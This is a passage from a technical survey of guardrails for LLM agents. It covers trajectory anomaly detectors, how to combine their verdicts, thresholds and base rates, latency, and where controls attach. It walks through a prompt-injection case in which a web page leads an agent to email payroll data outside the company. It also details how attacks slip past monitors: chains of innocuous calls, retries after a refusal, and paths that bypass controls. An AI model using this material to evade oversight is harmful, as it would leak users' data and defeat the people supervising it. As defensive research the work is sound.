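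Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. It caught 86 per cent of 3,802 abnormal sessions in the security benchmark RAS-Eval and 92 per cent of 184 failures of multi-agent systems in Who&When. Neither test set contains normal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. The network was trained on two other formats and could have flagged many of the abnormal sessions because they looked unfamiliar.

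### Locating the fault and rolling back

TrajAD needs examples of faults whose position in the session is known, which ordinary logs don't provide. Liu, Zhang and colleagues started from expert sessions in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated physical tasks. They planted a fault at a chosen step and had a language model continue the session from there. In the faulty sessions, the agent reasons wrongly or calls the wrong tool, repeats useless steps, or carries on when the task is finished or impossible. The dataset, TrajBench, has 63,484 sessions, half of them normal. Human reviewers checked 500 sessions and agreed with the recorded position of the fault in 94.5 per cent of them.

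TrajAD is a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on 90 per cent of the sessions and tested on the rest. Fine-tuning raised its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal sessions, from 70.4 to 81.8 per cent. Without fine-tuning, the larger Qwen3-8B reached only 67.9 per cent, so its size did not make up for the lack of training. The models were also tested on locating the error, and an answer counted only if it gave the right step and described the error roughly correctly. TrajAD did this in 53.8 per cent of cases, compared with at most 9.1 per cent for the models without fine-tuning.

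The host can run TrajAD at regular intervals and use the position of the first fault to roll the agent back. If TrajAD identifies step $l$ as the first fault, the host stops the agent, restores the state after step $l-1$ and lets the agent try again, which avoids restarting the whole task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe this procedure but don't report how many tasks it rescues. TrajAD identifies the right step in only about half of cases, so many rollbacks would go wrong. If the identified step is too late, the fault stays in the history, and if it is too early, the agent repeats good work, which could include a payment.

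Rollback also works only if the host can restore the earlier state. The host can restore files and databases from a snapshot, but it cannot recall an email, so the check has to run before any irreversible call as well as every few steps.

Undoing a mistake caused by an attack may not stop the agent from repeating it. Suppose TrajAD correctly identifies the payroll read, step 3, as the point where the office assistant went wrong. If the host restores the session to its state after step 2, the attacker's web page is still in the context, and the agent may follow its advice again. The host would have to remove the page or go back to before step 1. Finding where the attack entered is therefore a different task from finding the agent's first mistake. The original *AgentDoG* (2026), a guardrail that diagnoses unsafe sessions, includes a method for tracing an action back to the steps or sentences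 that triggered it. Its companion benchmark, *ATBench* (2026), cannot test this method because it labels only whole sessions.

### Guards trained on unsafe sessions

AgentDoG is one of the guard models that learn from both safe and unsafe sessions. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses only about 1,000 selected examples, with reasoning written by GPT-5.4. For an unsafe session, the model also identifies the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the resulting harm. TS-Guard, from *ToolSafe* (2026), checks each proposed call against the user's request and the history. It predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe. A companion method, TS-Flow, returns this feedback to the agent so the agent can reconsider.

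Jiao and Anderson compared several guards on six benchmarks, including TraceSafe, a collection of tool-calling sessions from 2026. In one experiment, they used pairs of TraceSafe sessions with identical messages and an identical final call. In one session of each pair, the call was unsafe because the tool's description lacked information. Three guards' scores ranked these pairs no better than chance, but a direction in the guards' internal states ranked up to 94 per cent of them correctly.

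Their detector, TACIT, therefore uses a model's internal states. Unlike DART, it doesn't need access to the agent's model, because it runs the log through a separate open model and scores that model's states with a small classifier. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent. Random guessing would score about 50 on a balanced benchmark. The TACIT results are for its strongest version on Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG | TACIT, trained on all six | TACIT, this benchmark left out |
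|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 66.3 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 89.4 |
| TraceSafe | 48.6 | 44.7 | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| ATBench | 38.9 | 63.3 | 94.5 | 58.7 |
| ASSEBench | 60.6 | 81.4 | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 35.9 | 43.3 | 72.7 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 62.5 | 48.2 | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| Average | 52.2 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The last column is the fairer comparison with AgentDoG, which did not train on these benchmarks either, although its training data come from the same generator as ATBench. TACIT's lead shrinks there from 24 points to about 5. On TraceSafe, neither guard does better than chance.

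The newer AgentDoG 1.5 is 92.2 per cent accurate on R-Judge and 72.4 per cent on ATBench, close to GPT-5.4's 93.3 and 73.7. A variant trained on verdicts and diagnoses together reached 78.4 per cent on ATBench, compared with 75.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both versions of AgentDoG 1.5 also raise many false alarms, which the accuracy figures don't show. The published precision and recall imply that the 72.4 per cent version flagged about 35 per cent of ATBench's safe sessions and the variant about 19 per cent. Scores from different papers aren't exactly comparable. In *RePolicy* (2026), 56.5 per cent of R-Judge sessions are unsafe, while the AgentDoG 1.5 figures imply about 53 per cent.

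All these tests use finished recordings. In *HASTE*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) instead ran several guards alongside working agents on two benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers many kinds of unsafe behaviour, and STAC builds attacks from chains of innocent-looking tool calls. The figures are averages over four agent models for Agent-SafetyBench and three for STAC.

| Defence | Agent-SafetyBench: attack success | Agent-SafetyBench: tasks completed safely | STAC: attack success |
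|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 44.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 44.9% | 43.6% | 63.2% |
| TS-Guard | 42.3% | 43.3% | 59.0% |
| Safiron | 40.7% | 37.2% | 36.2% |

TS-Guard hardly disturbed legitimate work but stopped few of the chains in STAC. Safiron, a guard trained on synthetic data, stopped far more of them, but it lowered the share of tasks completed safely on Agent-SafetyBench by seven percentage points. Its effect on legitimate work in sessions like those in STAC is unknown, because none of STAC's tasks can be completed safely.

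### Why an anomaly is not an attack

An agent can behave abnormally when nobody is attacking it. TraceAegis treats a triage tool that sends a patient with a cough to psychiatry as an anomaly, whether the tool is faulty or an attacker has tampered with it. TrajAD's planted faults are all mistakes, such as cleaning the same object twice. Faults like these are useful to detect, but a security team looking for attacks will count them as false alarms.

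Suppose an agent runs 10,000 sessions, of which 10 are attacks and 300 contain an honest mistake. A detector flags 96 per cent of abnormal sessions and 3 per cent of normal ones, roughly as TraceAegis did in the clinic with DeepSeek-V3. It raises about 590 alarms. Slightly more than half are correct, because the session contained an attack or a mistake, but only about 10 are attacks. An operator could send every flagged session to a person for review, but blocking them all would stop almost 600 sessions to prevent about 10 attacks.

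Conversely, an attack can contain no anomaly. STAC's chains consist of calls that agents make every day, and most still succeeded with TS-Guard running. In AgentDojo the injected task reads like an ordinary request, which helps explain AgentDoG's score of 48.2 there. Checking that each call obeys its tool's rules doesn't solve this. *TRACE* (2026) separates such compliance from safety, because a gradual shift in intent or a hidden trigger may be evidence of risk without violating any explicit constraint. If the clerk emails the payroll comparison to an outside address every month, an attacker who has taken over that address can receive it without any unusual step.

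### When normal behaviour changes

Companies add tools, rewrite workflows and switch to new models, and each change alters what a normal session looks like. TraceAegis fails any session that contains an unfamiliar unit, so a new tool would trigger an alarm every time the agent used it until the profile was rebuilt. A new model could also trigger alarms by using the old tools differently, for example by verifying an address before every email. Rebuilding the profile is risky too because, by design, new sessions can add relations between tools but never cancel old ones. An attack that slips into the training log therefore stays in the profile as normal behaviour, as does a procedure that the company has since abandoned.

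Direct measurements of this drift are scarce. The nearest substitute is testing on unfamiliar data, and the results of those tests differ. TACIT's average fell from 86.2 to 65.7 when Jiao and Anderson left out each benchmark in turn, though some of that drop may reflect labels, because each benchmark has its own definition of unsafe. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained TrajAD without the simulated physical tasks and then tested it on them, its macro-F1 for detection fell only from 83.8 to 83.1 per cent, while its success at locating the fault fell from 52.5 to 38.3 per cent. However, the same procedure had planted the faults in every domain, so the test changed the subject of the sessions more than the kind of fault.

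Guards trained on general data also need updates. AgentDoG 1.5 needed new risk categories and extra training on the agents' log formats to cover Codex and OpenClaw, two coding and automation agents. It reached 80.0 and 84.0 per cent accuracy, but only after these changes. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which scores sessions with common tools separately from those with unseen tools. *UniGuard* (2026) instead varies the format, using sessions written in the style of different agent frameworks.

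Retraining can make a guard stricter as well as better at recognising attacks. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), ten rounds of training reduced the attack success rate with a Qwen3-14B guard to 7.9 per cent on tests outside the training domains, but raised the share of harmless calls that the guard blocked from about 2.0 to 5.9 per cent. *AgentPolicyForge* counts this as a net gain because it weights both changes equally, but harmless calls vastly outnumber attacks in normal use. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a harmless session of 20 calls would rise from about 33 to 70 per cent.

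## Combining the layers into one decision

Layers that check the same tool call can disagree, and the host still has to decide whether to run it. In the payroll session, a prompt classifier might find nothing wrong with the email while a trajectory detector gives the session a high score. How the host combines the two results determines whether the email goes out and how often the host blocks harmless work.

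### Five ways to combine verdicts

| Method | Misses | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if any layer fires | Only attacks that every layer misses | Up to the sum of the layers' rates | The slowest layer, if they run in parallel |
| Block only if several agree | Attacks that too few layers catch | Only cases that several layers flag | The slowest layer, if they run in parallel |
| Cascade | Anything that any stage wrongly clears for good | Fewer, if later stages can cancel alarms | Short for most calls, long for the rest |
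| Weighted or learned fusion | Set by one threshold on the fused score | Set by the same threshold | The slowest layer, plus a sum |
| Prompt score as a feature | Set by the trajectory detector's threshold | Set by the same threshold | The prompt classifier, then the detector |

Suppose layer $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of attacks and flags a share $f_i$ of harmless cases. If any layer can block and the layers' errors are independent, the whole stack has a miss rate $M$ and a false-alarm rate $F$ of

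$$M = \prod_i m_i, \qquad F = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i).$$

If their errors were independent, two layers that miss 20 and 30 per cent of attacks and flag 2 and 3 per cent of harmless cases would together miss 6 per cent of attacks and flag 4.9 per cent of harmless cases. If their errors were not independent, they could together miss 0 to 20 per cent of attacks and flag 3 to 5 per cent of harmless cases. Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, multiply miss rates in this way for a stack that guards language models in roadside traffic systems. They warn that the result is optimistic, because a disguise that gets an attack past the classifier may also weaken the later layers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, tested twelve detectors of injections aimed at web agents. Combining detectors caught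 more attacks and slightly increased false alarms, but some attacks got past both the text and the image detectors.

If the host instead blocks only when both layers of the pair fire, it misses 44 per cent of attacks and flags 0.06 per cent of harmless cases, assuming independent errors. A majority vote among similar judges can reduce both kinds of error. If three judges each miss 10 per cent of attacks and flag 5 per cent of harmless cases, and their errors are independent, their majority vote would miss 2.8 per cent and flag 0.7 per cent. Dewangan and Msahli use such a vote after the model has made its decision. Their judges receive only fixed fields, such as the type of action and a risk score, so injected text cannot reach them. Voting works badly for layers that examine different things. Only the trajectory detector can recognise an attack spread over several steps, and two layers that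 judge single items would outvote it.

A cascade runs fast checks first and passes only some cases to slower ones. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), the stages are a set of regular expressions, a small classifier on a CPU and a larger model on a GPU. A stage with attack score $s$ blocks if $s > 0.5 + \delta$, allows if $s < 0.5 - \delta$ and sends the rest to the next stage. In *SafeHarness* (2026), a language model answers SAFE, UNCERTAIN or UNSAFE, and the host converts these answers to risk scores of 0.15, 0.55 and 0.85. Only uncertain calls go to a slower check of whether the user's intent or an injection caused them. If the first stage takes time $t_1$, the next takes $t_2$ and a share $q$ of cases goes on, the average delay is $t_1 + q\,t_2$. A wider margin $\delta$ increases $q$ but leaves fewer decisions to the weaker model, whose confident mistakes are not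 corrected by later stages.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a cascade whose last step reviews alarms rather than uncertain cases. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first let through routine tool calls, such as file reads and edits inside the project. A language model, told to err towards blocking, gives a one-word verdict on each remaining call. It reasons at length only if the verdict is to block. On 10,000 real tool calls, this reasoning step cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. It also raised misses from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent on 1,000 synthetic examples of data theft. The step could not have reduced misses, because it can only cancel alarms. With only 52 cases of overstepping, the true miss rate after the reasoning step could be from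 about 9 to 30 per cent.

A cascade saves little if its first stage is poor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small, fast decision models, describes an answer-grading test in which the fast model performed close to chance and passed 92.3 to 100 per cent of cases to the slow judge. In another grading task, the slow judge repeated 96 per cent of the fast model's confident mistakes. Neither test concerned security, but a guardrail cascade built from two similar language models could fail in the same ways.

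Fusion replaces the separate verdicts with one score. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), a system for detecting false statements by language models, turns each detector's probability $p_m$ into log-odds and adds them with learned weights:

$$p = \sigma\Bigl(\beta_0 + \sum_m \beta_m \ln\frac{p_m}{1-p_m}\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The system learns the weights from data that the detectors did not train on, since detectors tend to be overconfident on their own training examples. With weights of 1 and $\beta_0 = 0$, two scores of 0.70 fuse to 0.84, so a host that blocks at 0.80 would stop a case that neither layer would stop alone. But scores of 0.95 and 0.05 fuse to 0.50, so a low score from one layer can cancel a high score from the other. Absolute prohibitions therefore belong in a separate rule that does not depend on the fused score.

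A combined decision normally has to wait for every layer to finish. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) reduces the work by running only a random subset of its small prompt classifiers on each prompt. This is reasonable for classifiers that do the same job, but choosing randomly among different kinds of layers would sometimes leave out the trajectory detector.

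The prompt classifier's score can also be a feature in the trajectory detector, as it is in CRA-Net. A decision tree can then learn that a score of 0.35 for a web page is weak evidence of an attack by itself but strong evidence if the agent later emails an address from that page. The detector can therefore catch more attacks without a lower threshold for every page, and the page's score is ready long before the email. However, the detector may need retraining whenever the classifier changes, and an attacker who evades the classifier also weakens the detector. For this reason, the classifier should still be able to block on its own.

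### Allow, restrict or block

Where to put a threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Dewangan and Msahli choose the one that minimises

$$c_{\text{fp}}\,\mathrm{FPR}(\tau) + c_{\text{fn}}\,\mathrm{FNR}(\tau),$$

where FPR and FNR are the false-alarm and miss rates, and $c_{\text{fp}}$ and $c_{\text{fn}}$ are the costs of one error of each kind. Their classifier flagged 2.7 per cent of harmless inputs and missed 2.0 per cent of attacks at a threshold of 0.42, compared with 1.2 and 6.9 per cent at 0.55. By this formula, 0.42 is better unless a false alarm costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a miss. But the formula leaves out how rare attacks are. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, 0.42 is better only if a miss costs more than about 306 times as much as a false alarm. The published error rates also need some care, because the paper reports more misses at 0.30 than at 0.42,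 and lowering a threshold cannot increase misses on the same scores.

When a doubtful case falls between Yu and Guo's two thresholds, the host can respond without stopping the work. It can disable privileged tools, ask for confirmation, or send the case to a stronger check, such as a slower LLM judge. Disabling tools is immediate and needs nobody's attention, but it can leave a legitimate task unfinished. A judge adds delay and expense but doesn't interrupt the user. Confirmation pauses the task until somebody answers. In OpenAI's kit, the run returns a saved state instead of executing the call, and the application can resume from that state hours later. For security work, OpenAI advises against running the call if the review times out.

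A small calculation shows where the two thresholds should lie. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is part of an attack, $L$ the loss if the attack succeeds, $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless action and $C$ the cost of restricting any action. Restriction stops a share $d$ of attacks. The expected costs are

$$\text{allow: } pL, \qquad \text{restrict: } C + p(1-d)L, \qquad \text{block: } (1-p)B.$$

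Restricting becomes cheaper than allowing above $\tau_1$, and blocking becomes cheaper than restricting above $\tau_2$:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{C}{dL}, \qquad \tau_2 = \frac{B-C}{B+(1-d)L}.$$

With $L = 1000$, $B = 20$ and $C = 1$, the host should restrict when the probability of an attack is between 0.1 and 16 per cent if restriction stops 90 per cent of attacks. If it stops only 15 per cent, the range shrinks to between 0.7 and 2.2 per cent. A weak confirmation step is therefore worth using in few cases, and a host that relies on one should block at a much lower probability of attack.

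### The payroll session turn by turn

The office assistant's session shows how the layers work together when the attack comes through the web page. All scores in the table are illustrative. The prompt classifier blocks at 0.50. The trajectory detector starts restricting at 0.30 and blocking at 0.80. Either layer can block on its own.

| Turn | Rule filter | Prompt classifier | Trajectory detector | Decision | State carried forward |
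|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the tax page | No match | 0.10 | 0.02 | Allow | Untrusted page in context, with its addresses on record |
| 2. Summarise it | No match | 0.05 | 0.02 | Allow | Unchanged |
| 3. Read the payroll file | Marks the file as sensitive | 0.35 | 0.38 | Restrict | Salaries in context, and sending data outside now needs approval |
| 4. Email the comparison | No match | 0.45 | 0.86 | Block | One refused attempt, with the address and the reason |

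At turn 3 the host allows the read but restricts what the agent can do next. The email would therefore have needed approval even if the detector had scored it only 0.20. The restriction has to cover every tool that can send data outside the company, because after the refusal the agent may try to put the salaries in a shared document.

With the same scores, several of the other methods would have let the email through. A majority vote would have allowed it because only one of the three layers flags it at turn 4. A cascade that runs the trajectory detector only after the prompt classifier has flagged something would also have allowed it, because the classifier's score of 0.45 is below its threshold. A margin of 0.10 around 0.50 would barely have been enough to send the email on to the next stage. A behavioural detector takes a few milliseconds, so the host can run it on every proposed action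 and keep the cascade for slower judges.

If the attacker types the requests from the clerk's account, every action falls within the request and no address comes from the page. The detector might then score 0.22 at the payroll read and 0.62 at the email, so the host asks for confirmation. It should ask a second person, or the clerk on another device, and must not ask through the clerk's account, where the attacker would approve. The monthly email to the accountant might score 0.28 and go out without interruption. The first email to a new accountant would probably score about as high as the attack and need one confirmation.

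The host also has to update the state in the right order. *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against formal rules, first adds the proposed call to a temporary copy of the record, without a result, and tests whether the extended record breaks a rule. If the call passes and runs, Soteria adds the result and then tests the rules that depend on it. In the payroll session, the address on the tax page can enter the record only after the fetch, when the page's contents are known. If two calls run at the same time, the check on each one may not take the other into account.

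Soteria's record contains only the calls that ran. A trajectory detector also needs the refused calls, because repeated attempts are evidence. In Claude Code, the agent is told why a call was refused and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If every false alarm ended the session instead, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent would cut short about 55 per cent of harmless sessions with 200 checked calls, assuming independent errors.

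But the arrangement gives a hijacked agent more than one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of success within three attempts would be 43 per cent. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower. A host can reduce it further by making the detector stricter after each refusal.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

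In the simulated test, Yu and Guo's detector had a precision $P$ of 0.90 and a recall $R$ of 0.66. If a share $\pi$ of the test cases were attacks, its false-alarm rate was

$$f = R\,\frac{1-P}{P}\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

With equal numbers of attack and harmless cases, the false-alarm rate $f$ is 0.66 × 0.10 / 0.90, or 7.3 per cent. The equal split is an assumption because Yu and Guo balanced the full sessions but calculated precision and recall over about 6,000 partial sessions, and did not report how many of those were attacks. If 40 per cent were attacks, $f$ would be 4.9 per cent, and if 60 per cent were, it would be 11 per cent.

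Suppose that one case in 1,000 is an attack. In 100,000 cases, the detector catches 66 of the 100 attacks and also flags 7,326 of the 99,900 harmless cases. Its precision is therefore 66 / 7,392, so about 0.9 per cent of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 7.3 per cent to 0.066 per cent.

The argument comes from research on network intrusion detection. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 records in the million belong to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions,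 limit such a system, because operators learn to ignore it. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), adds studies from power stations and factories, which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

Recent detectors for agents have the same problem. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that one of their detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise 12.2 false alarms for every real one if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go off course, reports that 60 per cent of an LLM judge's alarms were real. But 8.1 per cent of its test cases were harmful, a rate the paper calls realistic. If one case in 1,000 were harmful, and the judge kept the same recall (95.4 per cent) and false-alarm rate (5.6 per cent), only 1.7 per cent of its alarms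 would be real.

The rarity of attacks also changes what a score means. If a detector trained on balanced data gives well-calibrated probabilities, its score of 0.86 for the payroll email corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1 that the email is an attack. If only one case in 1,000 is an attack, those odds must be divided by 999, which gives a probability of about 0.6 per cent. On the costs assumed above, and with a restriction that stops 90 per cent of attacks, the host should hold the email for confirmation instead of blocking it. A larger loss from leaked salaries would justify blocking.

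Suppose a second layer has a recall of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, with errors independent of the first layer's. Adding it under the any-layer rule catches more attacks but doesn't solve the false-alarm problem. A confirmation step instead cancels alarms. In the last two rows of the table, a judge with StepShield's error rates checks every alarm before the host blocks anything.

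| Arrangement | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory detector alone | 66 | 7,326 | 0.9% |
| Either layer fires | 86 | 9,177 | 0.9% |
| Trajectory detector, then judge | 63 | 410 | 13% |
| Either layer fires, then judge | 82 | 514 | 14% |

The second layer catches about 20 more attacks and raises about 1,850 more false alarms. The judge then removes 94 per cent of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses three or four attacks, so an any-layer rule works best here as the first stage of a cascade. The judge's figures are probably optimistic, because they come from a different benchmark and the harmless cases that reach the judge will be the most suspicious ones. In Abbasi and colleagues' test, changing only the mix of easy and difficult harmless sessions moved precision between 3.9 and 11.7 per cent. The error rates measured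 for Claude Code's cascade on real actions imply that its reasoning step would raise precision from 1.1 to 17 per cent if one action in 1,000 were dangerous.

People can also do the confirming, but they may be much worse at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers' refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At their overall rate, human confirmation would stop 9 of the 66 attacks that the trajectory detector flags.

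Anthropic has an interest in this result, and people may be more careful with their own projects than in a paid study. Anthropic's usage data suggest that the kind of question also matters, because users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3 per cent of permission prompts. A host should therefore ask rarely and explain what is unusual, for example that the salaries are about to go to an address from a web page. A detector that flags 7 per cent of harmless cases would trigger far too many questions unless a judge filtered its alarms first.

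The host can also postpone a decision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare. An agent's host can wait while the agent is reading and drafting, but it has to decide before the agent sends the email.

### A delay budget for one tool call

When checks run one after another, their delays add up, so the slowest check needs to run on as few calls as possible. The budget below uses Yu and Guo's timings for the first three checks. The judge's time comes from *RealGuard* (2026), which measured 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner, an eight-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning. The judge runs on the 9.3 per cent of calls flagged by either layer in the calculation above. The timings come from different hardware, so the total is only a rough guide.

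| Check | Time | Share of calls | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 0.4 ms | 100% | 0.4 ms |
| Behavioural detector | 4.6 ms | 100% | 4.6 ms |
| Prompt classifier | 43 ms | 100% | 43 ms |
| Reasoning judge | 792 ms | 9.3% | 73 ms |
| Whole cascade | 48 or 840 ms | | 121 ms |

Most calls wait 48 milliseconds and the rest wait 840, so the average of 121 milliseconds doesn't represent a typical call. Over 20 calls, the cascade adds about 2.4 seconds, compared with nearly 16 for a judge on every call. Using RealGuard's own eight-billion-parameter guard as the judge would reduce the longest wait to about 105 milliseconds. That guard reasons in internal vectors instead of written text and takes 57 milliseconds.

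Published timings often leave out part of the delay. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports 14 milliseconds of model computation for its cascade but 42 milliseconds on a live server, though with a different threshold. Heavy traffic adds more delay. In a load test of *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a guardrail for production systems, at least 90 per cent of checks met the target of 100 milliseconds at every load tested, but at 30 requests per second the slowest 1 per cent missed it. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 calls per session will have at least one check that slow in about 40 per cent of its sessions, if delays are independent.

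A guardrail labelled "rule-based" can also be slow. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time guardrails added to a robot's whole task. A purely rule-based guardrail added almost no time, and guard models that needed one call per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. RoboSafe, which also uses rules but has a language model reason about every low-level action, added 22.8 seconds.

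Some checks can run while the agent works, which hides their delay. A check on a fetched page can start when the page arrives and run while the model plans its next step. If planning takes 770 milliseconds, as Yu and Guo's figures imply, a 43-millisecond classifier finishes long before the model proposes an action, and even the 792-millisecond judge delays the action by only 22 milliseconds. If the check flags the page, the host has to discard both the page and the plan, because the model has already read the injected text. A check on the proposed action has to wait until the model finishes planning.

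That check has to finish before the agent acts if the host cannot undo the action, as with emails, payments, deletions and entries in long-term memory. Reading is usually safer, but a web request can leak salaries in its URL, so the host should check the request's parameters first. In OpenAI's kit, input checks run in parallel with the agent by default, so developers have to change that setting or attach a check to the tool itself. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails*, tool checks apply only to functions that developers define, so the kit's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a computer need separate protection.

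*AgentDoG 1.5* judges the session once, just before the agent's final reply, so the agent doesn't have to wait at every step. A proxy copies events to the guardrail while the agent works, which gives the guardrail the full history by the time it judges. This is quick and keeps a harmful answer from the user, but like any check on the final output, it comes too late to stop the payroll email.

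## Adding a trajectory detector to existing guardrails

A company that already runs a rule filter and a prompt classifier may keep no record of its sessions, because neither layer needs one. A trajectory detector needs that record, so the company may have to start recording sessions as well as train a model. The detector is compatible with the existing layers if it receives every relevant event in order, returns verdicts that the host can carry out, and never loosens another layer's decision.

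### Hooks, proxies and gateways

Developers can attach a detector at a hook, a proxy or a gateway. A hook is a function that an agent framework runs in response to an event, such as a proposed tool call. A proxy sits between the host and the language model, and a gateway sits between the host and the tools.

| Position | Information available | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
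| Framework hook | User messages, tool calls, results and the session's identifier | A message or a tool call | Operations that bypass the framework's tool calls |
| Proxy before the model | The text sent to the model and the tool calls it proposes | A request to the model, or a reply that contains a tool call | Whether the host ran the call |
| Gateway before the tools | The arguments and metadata of calls that pass through it | Those calls | The user's message, and tools that the host runs itself |

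In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude, a hook that runs before a tool call can deny the call, ask a person to approve it or rewrite its arguments. A hook that runs afterwards can replace the result before the model reads it, but cannot undo the call. A hook that the agent does not wait for can only observe. A detector therefore needs a hook after each call to update its record of the session, and a blocking hook before each call to decide whether to allow it.

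A hook can also miss actions because its filter is too narrow. In Anthropic's example, a hook on the file-writing tools protects a settings file, but it does not run if the agent writes the same file with a shell command. The hook for a detector that has to follow the whole session should have no filter.

The tool checks in OpenAI's kit can skip a call, replace its result or halt the run. According to OpenAI's documentation, they don't cover the built-in tools or handoffs, in which one agent passes the task to another. If the office assistant handed the payroll comparison to a separate email agent, no tool check would run until that agent called a tool.

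LiteLLM, a widely used proxy, can run a guardrail before, during or after the model call. If the guardrail runs during the call, LiteLLM holds back the reply until the check finishes. Fiddler, which supplies one such guardrail, notes that a check run this way can block the input but not change it. Fiddler scans messages and tool-call arguments but not tool definitions, so it would miss an instruction hidden in a tool's description. A proxy also receives each request separately, so the host has to label requests with a session identifier for the detector to link them.

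AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a gateway that intercepts tool traffic and checks each request against policies stored outside the agent's code, so a security team can change a policy without changing the agent. In the payroll session, a gateway in front of the mail server would receive the address and the comparison. It could trace the address to the tax page only if the web fetch had also passed through it.

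AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* also describes how to extend a filter that covers only the model's input and output. The method uses hooks to add three checkpoints for tool data without changing the tools or the agent's logic.

### Which actions the controls check

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measures how much of an agent's activity is checked by controls in different positions. It lists 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as a call to a remote tool, a subprocess or a direct network connection, and compares eight designs, including one with no control.

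Their method has two stages. The first examines a control's source code and predicts which paths it can check. The second runs 15 fixed test actions, seven of them tool calls, on a real agent framework. A script replays the actions, so no language model can vary them, while a sensor records what happens in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles file, process and network operations. Comparing the control's log with the sensor's record shows whether each action was checked by the control, bypassed it, or was prevented by something else, such as a network block.

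| Position of the control | Paths checked, by analysis | Test actions checked |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 of 15 | Remote tool calls only |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3, and 1 more prevented | All 7 tool calls |
| Permission checks in the host | 5 | All 7 tool calls |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 7 of the other 8 actions, and no tool calls |

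ActPlane, the control tested in the kernel, could in principle have checked 13 paths, but eight of the 15 actions bypassed it because it had no hooks for them. Judging from the separate runs, ActPlane and the host's permission checks would together have covered 14 actions, all except one network message. A kernel control also works with file paths and network addresses, without information about which tool or session they belong to.

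Five paths bypass every design above the kernel:

- file or network operations that a tool's code performs directly
- requests to a helper program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- background processes that outlive their call
- requests that a tool server sends back to the host

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls above the kernel adds information but not coverage. This is true of the five paths here but too strong as a general claim. In their analysis, the host's checks cover subprocesses and a network block prevents direct connections, but no single design above the kernel does both.

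One of their examples also seems wrong. They list Claude Code's file-writing tool under direct operations, which supposedly bypass the host's checks, but Anthropic documents a hook that denies such a call. The hook would still miss a file operation that the tool's code performed if it did not appear in the call's arguments.

The test actions cover only four of the 15 paths, so most of the analysis is untested. An action counts as "checked" if it reached a control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

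A missing action also damages every later decision a trajectory detector makes. Suppose the office assistant reads the payroll file through a script that the host does not log. The count of high-risk calls by the time of the email falls from two to one, and the host never imposes the restriction at turn 3. The escalation feature rises from 2.33 to 3.00 because the record jumps from public pages to an outside email. The same happens in the monthly session with the accountant, so incomplete logs can cause false alarms as well as misses. A later layer that reads the same log cannot correct this. The operating system's record can supply the missing events, as it did for King and colleagues' detectors.

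### One record for all the layers

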